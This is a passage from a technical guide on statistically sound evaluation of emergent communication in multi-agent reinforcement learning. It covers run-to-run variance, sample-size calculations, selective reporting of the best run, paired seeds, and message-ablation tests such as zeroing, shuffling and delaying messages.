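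**Rescaling.** Gorsane and colleagues recommend rescaling rewards before combining tasks, so that the lowest result among the algorithms becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled score shows where an algorithm falls between the worst and the best, not its accuracy. If three algorithms win 60%, 70% and 80% of battles and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. *SACHI* sets the scale using only the other methods' results, so its own method can score above 1.

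**Averaging over agents.** When each agent has its own reward, the mean reward per agent depends on how many agents are rewarded for a success as well as how often the team succeeds. If only one agent in a team of four earns 1 for each success, the mean is 0.25 even when the team succeeds every time.

### The same accuracy with a quarter of the reward

In the maze experiments of Jha and colleagues, the reward includes a penalty and is averaged over agents. They trained teams with a shared reward, both with and without messages, and a communicating team in which each agent earned a reward only when it reached the exit itself. The table gives averages over the last 20 of 200 training updates, along with the accuracy that the formula would give if success were worth 1 and failure 0.

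| Team | Mean reward | Accuracy by the formula | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, messages | 0.793 | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Individual reward, messages | 0.198 | 19.8% | 89.3% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 0.694 | 69.4% | 75.8% |

The two communicating teams succeeded equally often, and they were also close on held-out mazes. Judging them by reward would wrongly suggest that individual rewards had badly hurt the team's performance.

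The token cost explains the gap between 79.3% and 89.4%. A successful team earns

1 − 0.25 × (tokens generated / tokens allowed)

and a failed team earns 0. Success is therefore worth between 0.75 and 1. A mean reward of 0.793 could by itself mean any accuracy from 79.3% to 100%. Dividing the mean reward by the recorded success rate gives 0.793 / 0.894 ≈ 0.887, the average reward for a success. Successful teams must have used about 45% of their tokens, since 1 − 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.887.

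With individual rewards, only the agent that reaches the exit earns anything, and the episode ends as soon as one does. At most one agent in four can earn a reward. If successful teams used about the same share of their tokens as before, the mean reward per agent should be

0.893 / 4 × 0.887 ≈ 0.198

which matches the recorded figure. Dividing by four works only because the maze has a single winner. In the number-sorting task, several agents can submit the correct list and earn a reward in the same episode, so the mean reward also depends on how many of them do.

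The token cost also distorts the comparison between teams with and without messages. Their rewards differ by 0.099, but their success rates differ by 13.6 percentage points. The same calculation shows that successful silent teams used only about 34% of their tokens, so they received more reward per success. Reading the difference in reward as a difference in accuracy would therefore understate the gain by more than a quarter.

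The rewards alone don't determine these success rates, so the experimenter has to record success separately for every episode, using a definition that is the same for both teams and doesn't depend on how the reward is set up. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to follow a moving target, records an identifier for each test episode, whether the agent succeeded and whether it collided with anything. For a test of communication, the record should also include each agent's reward, the number of messages, and the number of tokens generated and read.

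## Why is one training run per condition too few?

The standard errors calculated so far leave out the variation between training runs, even though Δ(B) is an average over those runs. Each run starts from its own training seed, a number that sets its random choices. Communicating teams are especially likely to vary between seeds, because a team may learn a message code in one run and not in another.

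### Training runs and test episodes

Suppose an experimenter trains R teams in the same way and tests each on E independent episodes. The teams' true accuracies vary between runs with variance σ²_run. Results also vary from episode to episode within a team, with variance σ²_episode, so a test of E episodes adds noise with variance σ²_episode / E to each team's score. Averaging over R teams divides both variances by R, and the variance of the estimated mean is

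σ²_run / R + σ²_episode / (R × E)

Adding test episodes or evaluation seeds reduces only σ²_episode / (R × E), because both repeat the test on the same weights. Reducing σ²_run / R requires new training runs.

A common mistake is to pool the episodes from all runs and treat them as one large sample. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, warns against this because 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Pooling can make the standard error ten times too small, as the following example shows.

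### A code that emerges in 60% of runs

In a hypothetical task, non-communicating teams always reach 70% accuracy. Teams with a communication channel develop a useful code in 60% of training runs and then reach 95%. In the other 40%, the agents never agree on a code, the messages distract them, and accuracy is 50%. The true mean for communicating teams is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77%, so the true gain is 7 percentage points.

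An experimenter who trains one team per condition will measure either +25 or −20, never the average gain of 7 points. The standard deviation between runs is 45 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 22 points. The table shows the effect of adding more communicating runs, ignoring test noise.

| Communicating runs | Standard error of the gain | Chance that the measured gain is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points | 40% |
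| 3 | 13 points | 35% |
| 5 | 10 points | 32% |
| 10 | 7 points | 17% |
| 40 | 3.5 points | 2% |

With ten runs, the default that Gorsane and colleagues proposed, the standard error is as large as the gain. The gain equals two standard errors at about 40 runs. Even then, the measured gain will be less than two standard errors about half the time, because it is as likely to be below the true gain of 7 as above it.

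Testing each run for longer barely reduces the standard error. With ten runs, raising the number of test episodes per run from 32 to 320 lowers it from 7.3 to 7.0 points, and even unlimited testing would leave it at 7.0. Spreading the same 3,200 episodes over 40 runs would halve it. An experimenter who pooled the 3,200 episodes from ten runs as if they were independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points and could confidently report either a loss or a gain.

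Real experiments are usually less extreme, but they follow the same pattern. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the sources of variation separately for single agents that search a small grid for a red ball. Thirty training runs of a network with memory averaged 84.0%, and thirty runs of a network without memory averaged 58.9%. The standard deviations between runs were 8.7 and 8.2 points. Reveron-Fonseca then tested every finished agent three more times with fresh randomness. Test noise accounted for a quarter of the variance in the gap between the two networks.

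From these figures, detecting a true gap of 5 points would take 43 runs of each network with one test per run, or 36 with three tests per run. Removing the test noise entirely would lower the number only to about 32. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would take 21 runs of each network if the claim is about the 64 maps in the test, but 178 if it is about new maps. In that case, adding maps takes far less compute than adding runs.

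### How often a code emerges

In the invented example, no individual team has the mean accuracy of 77%. A method that always reached 77% would have the same mean but would call for different decisions. Someone using the unreliable method could test each finished team on development problems and retrain it if it had found no communication code. At a success rate of 60%, this takes 1.7 training runs on average and yields a team with 95% accuracy. Someone who can train only once has a 40% chance of ending up worse off than with no channel.

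A report should therefore give not only the mean but also the share of runs in which a code emerged, and the accuracy with and without one. Eccles and colleagues did this when they counted successes over 50 runs. The share also shows where to look for improvements. If it is low, the method needs to produce a code more reliably. If it is high but the gain is small, the code may be poor or the task may not need one.

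The share of runs in which a code emerges needs its own confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good model, although it concerns a different kind of learning. It uses 50 training seeds and gives a Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed will reach a certain stage. When all 50 seeds reach the stage, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. In the invented example, a channel is worth having on average only if a code emerges in more than 44% of runs, since 50 + 45 × 0.44 ≈ 70. Six successes in ten runs give an interval of 31% to 83%, which includes 44%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the channel is worth having. Twenty-four successes in 40 runs give an interval of 45% to 74%, which is just high enough to show that it is.

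Counting successful runs requires a threshold, and a badly placed one adds noise. Under Reveron-Fonseca's protocol, an agent had "acquired" the task once it reached 75% in two validation tests in a row, each on 32 maps. Many agents scored near 75%. Replaying the same saved agents with fresh randomness changed the pass/fail result for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and test noise made up 76% of the variance in that result. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 runs of each network, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in accuracy. The threshold works best in a gap between two clusters of scores. If some teams score 95% and the others 50%, a threshold of 75% with 320 test episodes would almost never misclassify a run.

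### Reporting the best run

If the experimenter trains five communicating teams and reports only the best, the reported gain will almost always be 25 points, because the probability that at least one team finds a code is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Reporting only the best silent team as well doesn't correct the error, because that team's result is also 70%. Dropping runs that "failed to converge" has the same effect, because it removes exactly the runs in which the channel did harm.

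In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue that training N times and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training once. They are replying to the defence of this practice that people would train several teams and keep the best in real use. If N is five, one run of the new algorithm consists of five training runs and a selection, so it uses five times the compute, and measuring its average performance takes several sets of five. In the invented example, someone with a budget of 5B could expect a gain of about 24.5 points from the channel. That is a legitimate result at budget 5B, provided the silent condition also gets 5B and the best use is made of it, but it does not measure Δ(B).

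Selecting the best run favours whichever method's results vary more. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) lists both the mean and the best of ten runs for a standard task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| System | Mean reward | Standard deviation between runs | Best run |
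|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | −114.2 | 17.0 | −91.0 |
| Standard messages | −118.9 | 26.2 | −88.5 |

The silent system has the better mean, but the communicating system has the best single run. The difference in means is about half its standard error, so the data don't establish which system is better. A reader who saw only the last column would still conclude that messages had helped.

### When the silent teams vary more

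Training without a channel is sometimes the less reliable condition. Amoh and colleagues also built a simulated hospital in which three specialist physicians treat 100 patients. Each physician sees only the risks in its own specialty, and treatments can interact badly. A random policy earns about −96. Over ten runs without messages, the mean reward was −81.6 with a standard deviation of 128.6, and the researchers counted three runs as collapses. Ten runs with standard messages averaged 21.0 with a standard deviation of 10.3, and none collapsed.

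The gain of about 103 points is 2.5 times its standard error of 41, so messages, or something else that differs between the two systems, very probably helped. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 195 points, so the size of the benefit is still very uncertain after ten runs. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the silent runs.

The mean also combines two possible benefits, a better policy and fewer collapses. If the collapses caused all the spread among the silent runs, the seven other runs would have averaged around zero and the three collapsed ones around −270. Messages would then have added only about 20 points to a silent team that trained normally, and the rest of the gain would come from preventing collapses. The published figures don't show whether this happened, which is a reason to publish every run's score. It is also uncertain whether messages prevent collapses.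 If the two systems were equally likely to collapse, three collapses among 20 runs would all fall in the same group about one time in five.

The experimenter can reduce the uncertainty without extra compute by giving more of the runs to the condition whose results vary more. Fifteen silent runs and five communicating ones would have lowered the standard error from about 41 to 34.

### Confidence intervals from a few runs

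Many researchers calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. With ten runs, a computer draws ten scores at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these means is the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap can only resample outcomes that appeared in the runs. In the invented example, there is a 28% chance that three communicating runs all find a code or all fail to find one. Every bootstrap sample is then identical, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 95% or 50% and misses the true mean of 77%. A nominal 95% interval based on three runs therefore contains the true mean only 72% of the time.

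Agarwal and colleagues tested how many runs are needed for reliable confidence intervals. They trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari video games and treated the average over all 200 runs as the true score. They then drew 10,000 small sets of runs, calculated an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true score. For scores that combined all 26 games, the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and about right with ten. For the mean score on a single game, they needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games they were still too narrow at 30. Most experiments on communication report results for individual tasks, so the minimum of 20 to 30 runs applies to them.

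For combined scores, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. A few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while the median uses little of the data and needs many more runs. On the 26 games, they estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs per game. The bootstrap for a combined score should be stratified, meaning it resamples the runs separately within each task.

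The interquartile mean can hide failures to communicate, however, because it drops the lowest quarter of runs, which may contain every run in which no code emerged. If a code emerged in 80% of runs on one task, with the same accuracies as before, the ordinary mean would be 86% but the interquartile mean would be 95%, as if the method never failed. Reporting the share of successful runs makes the failures visible. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the ordinary mean because someone who needs an algorithm to work reliably needs a measure that includes its bad runs.

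The experimenter should calculate an interval for the difference between the two conditions. Readers often compare the conditions' separate intervals by eye and conclude that there is no difference if they overlap, but this test is too strict. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, the difference may still be real. In one of the comparisons by Agarwal and colleagues, 5 to 15 runs per game were too few to establish an improvement that became clear with more runs.

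### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the spread between runs and on the smallest gain that matters. For two conditions with the same standard deviation σ between runs, a standard calculation gives

runs per condition ≈ 15.7 × σ² / (smallest gain)²

This number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates the number of runs per condition for a measured σ of 5 points: 16 to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain, and 99 for a 2-point gain.

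In the invented example, only the communicating teams vary, so the factor is half as large, 7.85. Detecting the 7-point gain with 80% probability takes about 78 communicating runs. This is more than the 40 needed to make the gain equal two standard errors, because the measured gain can fall below 7 points by chance.

The experimenter rarely knows σ in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating it from a pilot of about ten runs, then doing the calculation above with the smallest improvement the experimenter would care about. Using the gain observed in the pilot instead would be risky, because if that gain is too large by chance, the calculation will give too few runs. The experimenter should also fix the number of runs before the main experiment, because adding runs until the gain passes two standard errors produces false alarms far more often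 than 5% of the time.

A small pilot can underestimate the variation between runs as well as miss a gain from communication. *CRAX* (2026), a set of tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, compares results from three and 20 training seeds. With three, the methods' confidence bands overlapped too much to rank them for most of training. Confidence intervals were about a quarter as wide with five seeds as with two, and the paper concludes that adding seeds beyond the fifth helps little on most tasks. But intervals on the harder tasks were still wide at ten seeds, and low seed counts sometimes understated the variance. Five runs would be a poor rule for a communication experiment in which agents learn a code in some runs but not in others.

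Ranking many algorithms takes even more runs. Jordan and colleagues tested eight standard algorithms in 14 small, fast environments. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment to establish its true performance, then simulated experiments with between 10 and 1,000 runs per combination. Bootstrap confidence intervals were unreliable below about 100 runs, and identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands.

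This is much stricter than the ten runs that were enough for Agarwal and colleagues, probably in part because Jordan and colleagues corrected for many comparisons at once. The correction requires very high confidence in each interval, and the bootstrap estimates rare outcomes badly from a few runs. Comparing one communicating condition with one silent condition on one task is easier. Jordan and colleagues also found that the best algorithm is easier to identify when the candidates' performance differs widely. Their figures are a reason to distrust a ranking of ten communication methods based on five runs each, but they don't mean that every test of a channel needs a thousand runs.

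Common practice falls short of even the lenient figures. *SoK* (2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Thirty-eight do not discuss multiple training runs or variance, and only 22 both use several runs and analyse how much they vary.

Experimenters may already have enough compute for repeated final runs, even though limited compute is the usual reason given for doing only one. In the earlier example with 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per run, tuning took 60 runs per condition. Forty final runs would take two-thirds as much compute. An experimenter with enough compute for a wide search and one final run could instead narrow the search and repeat the final run many times.

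### Using the same seeds for both conditions

Pairing can make each run more informative. The experimenter trains a communicating and a silent team from the same training seed, calculates the difference between them, and repeats this for n seeds. If a seed makes the task easy or hard for both teams, its effect cancels out. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference as

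(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations between runs in the two conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their scores across seeds. When ρ is zero, pairing changes nothing. When ρ is positive it reduces the variance, and when ρ is negative it increases it.

Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns tax policy, running each of 22 seeds with and without a universal basic income, for 44 runs in total. When the government's objective combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when the same runs were treated as unrelated. The correlation between paired runs was 0.96, and an unpaired experiment would have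 needed about 20 times as many runs for equal precision. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled into, and that the basic income only adjusted that regime.

Pairing seeds may help communication experiments much less. In the invented example, the silent teams always score 70%, so σ₀ is zero and there is no shared variation for pairing to cancel. Reveron-Fonseca paired all 30 seeds, but the published interval for the gap implies that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Two unrelated sets of runs with the same spreads would give almost exactly the same figure, so pairing barely reduced the variance.

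Adding a channel also tends to break the match between paired runs. The communicating network may have a different number of initial weights, and sampling a message uses up a random number that the silent team would have used for something else. Using separate random number generators for the environment, the initial weights and the messages keeps at least the environment aligned. Even identical seeds don't guarantee identical runs. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because operations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable. Reveron-Fonseca trained on a laptop processor and reproduced the weights exactly.

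Pairing takes no extra compute, so it is usually worth doing. The experimenter should report the correlation and should not plan fewer runs on the assumption that it will be high.

### Several comparisons at once

A study of communication usually makes more than one comparison. It may test three vocabulary sizes on four tasks at two budgets, for a total of 24 comparisons. If the channel never helped and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, 24 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 71% of the time.

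Holm's correction keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the channel had no effect. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose tests on four tasks give 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The gains on the first two tasks are significant, and the procedure stops at 0.03, which would have been significant if it were the only test.

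The correction works only if it includes every comparison the experimenter planned, not just those that look promising. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons, ran two, and still corrected for three. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides its tests into seven families of 10 to 150 tests and corrects within each family. This is less strict than treating all the tests as one family, so readers need to know how the researchers grouped them.

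An experiment with few runs may be unable to reach significance after any correction for multiple comparisons. Both papers use a permutation test on paired differences. If the channel had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test computes the total for every combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as extreme as the observed total. With five pairs there are 32 combinations, so even if the communicating team does better in all five, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A single comparison at the 5% level needs at least six pairs, and passing Holm's first threshold with four comparisons needs at least eight.

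Agarwal and colleagues would rather avoid significance tests, because people read them as a verdict of "works" or "doesn't work". They recommend reporting the size of the difference with its confidence interval. A correction for multiple comparisons is still needed, because the more intervals a paper contains, the more likely it is that at least one excludes the true value.

### What a single run can support

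Sometimes a run takes weeks on many processors, so a second run is not feasible. The experimenter can still make claims that do not depend on an average over runs.

A single run that reaches 95% on held-out problems shows that the method can produce a team that accurate. The test episodes measure that team's accuracy precisely, but they don't show how often the method produces such a team. Jordan and colleagues suggest presenting results from few runs as demonstrations of possible outcomes and making softer claims about which method is better.

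A single training run can show that messages were necessary if silent teams cannot score above a known ceiling. A team that clearly beats that ceiling must have passed information between its agents. Jha and colleagues trained once per condition, but silent agents have almost no chance of success in their number-sorting task, so a lucky training run cannot explain a 93% success rate. The same argument fails for the maze, where silent teams can do well and another silent run might have done better.

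To study how learning proceeds within a run, Jordan and colleagues propose saving an algorithm partway through training, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect, and returning to the saved copy. An experimenter could continue training a saved team with and without its channel, using several new seeds for each. This takes a fraction of the compute of a full run and shows what the channel contributes to learning at that stage. The conclusion applies only to that team, because all the copies share its good or bad luck in finding a code.

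A single run cannot support a claim about the average gain unless the experimenter has other evidence of how much runs vary. Smaller versions of the experiment can provide some. Twenty runs with smaller networks may use less compute than one large run, and would show whether accuracy varies by 2 points or by 20. They cannot give an exact error bar for the large run, because the spread may change with scale. But if some of the small runs produce teams that learn a code and others do not, a gain of 25 points in the single large run is weak evidence about the average, no matter how many test episodes the team plays.

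## How can one tell that the messages caused the gain?

With enough training runs, an experimenter can show that teams with a channel score higher than teams without one. But a channel also adds weights, inputs and sometimes training losses, which could raise the score even if the agents ignored the messages. To show that the messages caused the gain, the experimenter also needs evidence about what the agents send and how they respond to it.

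### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to signal even when their partners ignore the messages and the speaker gains nothing from sending them.

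Their agents played matrix games, in which each agent has a table giving its reward for every combination of actions. The two agents saw both tables, took turns sending each other one symbol, and then acted at the same time. In the smallest version, each agent had two actions and four symbols. The agents' interests only partly overlapped. When the tables stayed the same every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When each round had new random tables, their messages began to predict their actions.

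Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is zero if the two are independent. With two actions, it is at most 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. They then trained agents under three altered conditions.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 1.43 |
| Partner sees a random symbol instead of the real one | 0.198 | 1.42 |
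| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 1.41 |

In the second row, the agents' symbols never reached their partners, so the symbols could not have influenced anyone. They still predicted the senders' actions as well as in normal training. Rewards were the same in all four conditions, within the margin of error.

The correlation between messages and actions came from the network's design. Each agent used one network with shared layers and separate outputs for the action and the message. For the agent to choose well, the last shared layer has to separate situations that call for different actions. The message output reads the same layer, so it tends to produce different symbols for those situations, even if its own weights are random. When the action and the message came from separate networks, the correlation almost disappeared.

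The symbols also gave little help to a partner who did read them. Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's action, and it did about as well with the reward tables alone as with the tables and the message.

Correlations can also make agents seem to listen when they don't. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. But if two hunters see the same prey, a message from one will predict the other's next move whether or not the other reads it. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates listening with an episode in which an agent that cannot see reverses direction one step after a teammate reports finding prey. This is persuasive because the agent could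 not have seen the prey itself, but it is only one episode. Replaying that step with a different message would show whether the agent would have turned anyway.

### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues propose a measure based on such replays, the causal influence of communication. For the effect of a message on the listener's next action, the calculation has five steps:

1. Generate a situation and hold everything the listener observes fixed, except the message.
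2. For each possible message m, find p(m), the probability that the speaker would send it here, and p(a | m), the probability that the listener would respond with action a.
3. Calculate the listener's overall probability of each action, p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a | m), summing over messages.
4. Calculate the mutual information, Σ p(m) p(a | m) ln[p(a | m) / p(a)], summing over messages and actions.
5. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

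Suppose the speaker is equally likely to send 0 or 1, and the listener goes left 90% of the time after a 0 and 10% of the time after a 1. Overall it goes left half the time. The causal influence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

A listener who goes left 60% of the time after either message has a causal influence of zero.

Now suppose that in a second, equally common situation the listener does the reverse and usually goes right after a 0. The influence is again 0.37, so the average is 0.37 too. An experimenter who pooled the records from both situations would find that the listener went left half the time after each message, and would wrongly conclude that it ignored the messages. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, has this weakness because it pools episodes.

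In the two-action matrix games, changing the message had almost no effect on the partner in 89% of test games. The published average is 1.408, but messages with no effect score 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the average influence was about 0.02.

The measure can also miss real communication. In the four-object game, a speaker with a perfect code always sends the same message for a given target. That message has probability 1, so the formula gives zero in every episode, even though the messages determine everything the listener does. Giving equal weight to all the messages in the speaker's code fixes this. Measuring effects on later actions requires following the agents for several steps.

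High influence is also weaker evidence when the agents were trained to have it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) uses a training loss that rewards messages for influencing the receiver. Without this loss, agents needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance. But the loss guarantees some influence, so evidence that the messages help has to come from the task score.

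### Is a higher reward enough?

According to Lowe and colleagues, a rise in reward from adding a channel is sufficient but not necessary evidence of communication. Agents that do better with a channel must be using it to pass something that affects their behaviour. However, agents may communicate and still score no higher than silent agents that coordinate through a learned convention.

A rise in reward is sufficient evidence that the messages helped only if the rise is real and the channel is the only difference between the agents. A measured rise may come from chance differences between training runs. Lin and colleagues measure listening by the gain in reward. For agents that learned to communicate from reward alone, they report gains of 0.017 ± 0.022 on one task and −0.030 ± 0.155 on another, which are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss.

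Agents that also learned to compress and reconstruct their observations, and sent the compressed version as their message, gained 0.266 and 0.807 on the same tasks, well beyond the reported error. But unless the silent agents train with the same loss, part of each gain may come from learning to compress observations, much as language training helped the silent hunters of Toquebiau and colleagues.

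The extra weights that read messages could also raise the score. Teams trained with scrambled messages, as in the matrix games, have the same networks and losses as the communicating teams. Including them in the comparison splits the gain in two:

J(real messages) − J(silent) = [J(real messages) − J(scrambled)] + [J(scrambled) − J(silent)]

If silent teams score 70%, teams with scrambled messages 71% and communicating teams 80%, then 9 of the 10 percentage points gained depend on the content of the messages. This split is approximate, because the noise in scrambled messages may lower those teams' scores.

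When agents have separate rewards, the total can also rise while one of them does worse. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) had a sender describe its target on a circle to a receiver whose own target lay some distance away. Each agent's loss was the angle between its target and the receiver's guess, and without communication both would average 90 degrees. When the targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart and messages were continuous, the receiver learned to find its own target almost exactly, while the sender usually did worse than with no channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation. They accept Lowe and colleagues' criterion for fully cooperative agents, but when agents' interests differ, they also require that both benefit.

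### Interfering with a trained team's messages

Interfering with a finished team's messages measures its reliance on them, not their benefit, and can show which of their properties matter.

| Intervention | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every message with zeros | Content and normal input values | The network may malfunction |
| Replace messages with random ones | Content and usual frequencies | Some random messages may never occur in normal use |
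| Swap in messages from other episodes | The link between message and situation | The new message may mislead |
| Deliver messages late | Timeliness | Old information may still be useful |

Setting messages to zero at test time can make an agent's score collapse even if the messages carried no information, because a trained network can depend on receiving its normal input values. Suppose again that a unit computes a = w·o + v·m + b from an observation o and a message m, and that it outputs a when a is positive and zero otherwise. If every message in training is the number 1, training may still arrive at v = 2 and b = −2, which cancel to leave a = w·o. Setting m to zero changes this to w·o − 2. Whenever w·o is between 0 and 2, the unit now outputs zero, and the agent loses information from its own observation. Swapping in a message from another episode would change nothing, because that message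 is also 1.

Lowe and colleagues warn that zeroed messages can make agents fail for this reason. Their formal definition of listening has the same problem. It compares an agent's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a vector of zeros, so a network that merely malfunctions on zeros would count as listening.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have had the same problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains that zeroing part of a network's internal state can make that part seem important even when replacing it with a more typical constant would do little harm. But in the image-recognition networks tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeros did significantly less damage than average values.

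Zeroing messages is a fairer test for agents that received zeros in training. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) randomly replaced teammates' messages with zeros during training, partly to prepare agents for broken communication links.

The clearest evidence that zeroing can mislead comes from language models. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) audited systems in which one model passes another its cache, the internal record it builds while processing text. On medical exam questions that the receiver could answer alone, zeroing the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Swapping in the cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.1. The receiver therefore needed a normal cache but did not detectably benefit from one that matched the question.

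Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender facts that the receiver needed to answer a question with four possible answers. One of the models they tested was right every time with the correct cache and 23% to 25% of the time with a cache of irrelevant facts, which is about what guessing would give. It was right only about 2% of the time with a zeroed cache, because zeroing had damaged the receiver so badly that it could no longer guess.

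**Random messages.** Random numbers with the same average and spread as real messages can still be unlike anything the network has received. In the same audit, random caches made accuracy collapse. Random symbols from a small vocabulary are safer, but they change how often each symbol appears. If a speaker normally sends 0 in 95% of steps, an equal mix of zeros and ones will be unfamiliar to the listener.

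Shuffling the messages among test episodes changes only which message goes with which situation. Every message is still a real one and appears as often as before. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors this kind of replacement for a network's internal values because each substitute occurs naturally.

If the messages caused the gain in a simple game with a private target, receivers should be right far more often with the true message than with a shuffled message or none. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports this pattern for six independent training runs. Receivers were right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none.

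When the receiver has useful information of its own, swapping in messages from other questions can lower its accuracy by more than the correct messages raised it. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver's accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the correct ones and 46.8% with messages from other questions. The 34-point drop after swapping shows that the receiver used the messages' content, but it is about four times the 8.2-point gain over no messages because the wrong messages also misled the receiver. The drop therefore measures how much the receiver relies on messages rather than how much it gains from them.

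A swap can also create a combination that never occurs in practice, such as a message that prey is to the north when the listener can see it to the south. Choosing a replacement from a similar situation reduces this problem. *LatBridge* (2026) matches replacements by length and by subject or task type, and replaces between 10% and 100% of each message to measure how accuracy changes with the share replaced.

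Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, swap messages between problems to measure how much of a gain comes from the messages' content. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages raised a small language model's accuracy by 15.0 points. Messages from other problems raised it by 8.3 points, so only the remaining 6.7 points (95% interval 0.4 to 12.5) came from content about the problem at hand. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the sender's message than with one from another problem, but 2.0 points lower than with the receiver's own message, although the interval for the second difference includes zero. The content therefore helped, but a second agent may not have been needed to supply it.

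One test is to delay the messages. A late message still comes from the same episode but describes a past situation. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) argues for comparing it both with no message and with the same message delivered on time. Suppose a report of the prey's position raises the score by 10 points over no message when it arrives on time. If it still adds 6 points when it arrives five steps late, most of its value comes from information that changes slowly. If it instead lowers the score by 3 points when late, the listener is treating old information as current.

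The best time to exchange messages depends on the task. In one task from Gazzaev and colleagues, the first agent knows which code it needs and the second has the list of codes. The agents succeeded 100% of the time when they could exchange a request and then a reply, but only 10.8% of the time when they could exchange messages just once, at the end. On the science questions, where each agent can study its fact alone, they scored 87.8% with a single late exchange and 80.8% with four earlier ones.

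### A grid-world test

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a 6-by-6 grid. Each agent sent one bit per step, and the agents shared a reward. After training, they replaced every message with 0 and tested the agents again.

| What the agents see | Success with normal messages | Success with every message set to 0 |
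|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Only objects within a range of three cells | 31.89% | 30.26% |

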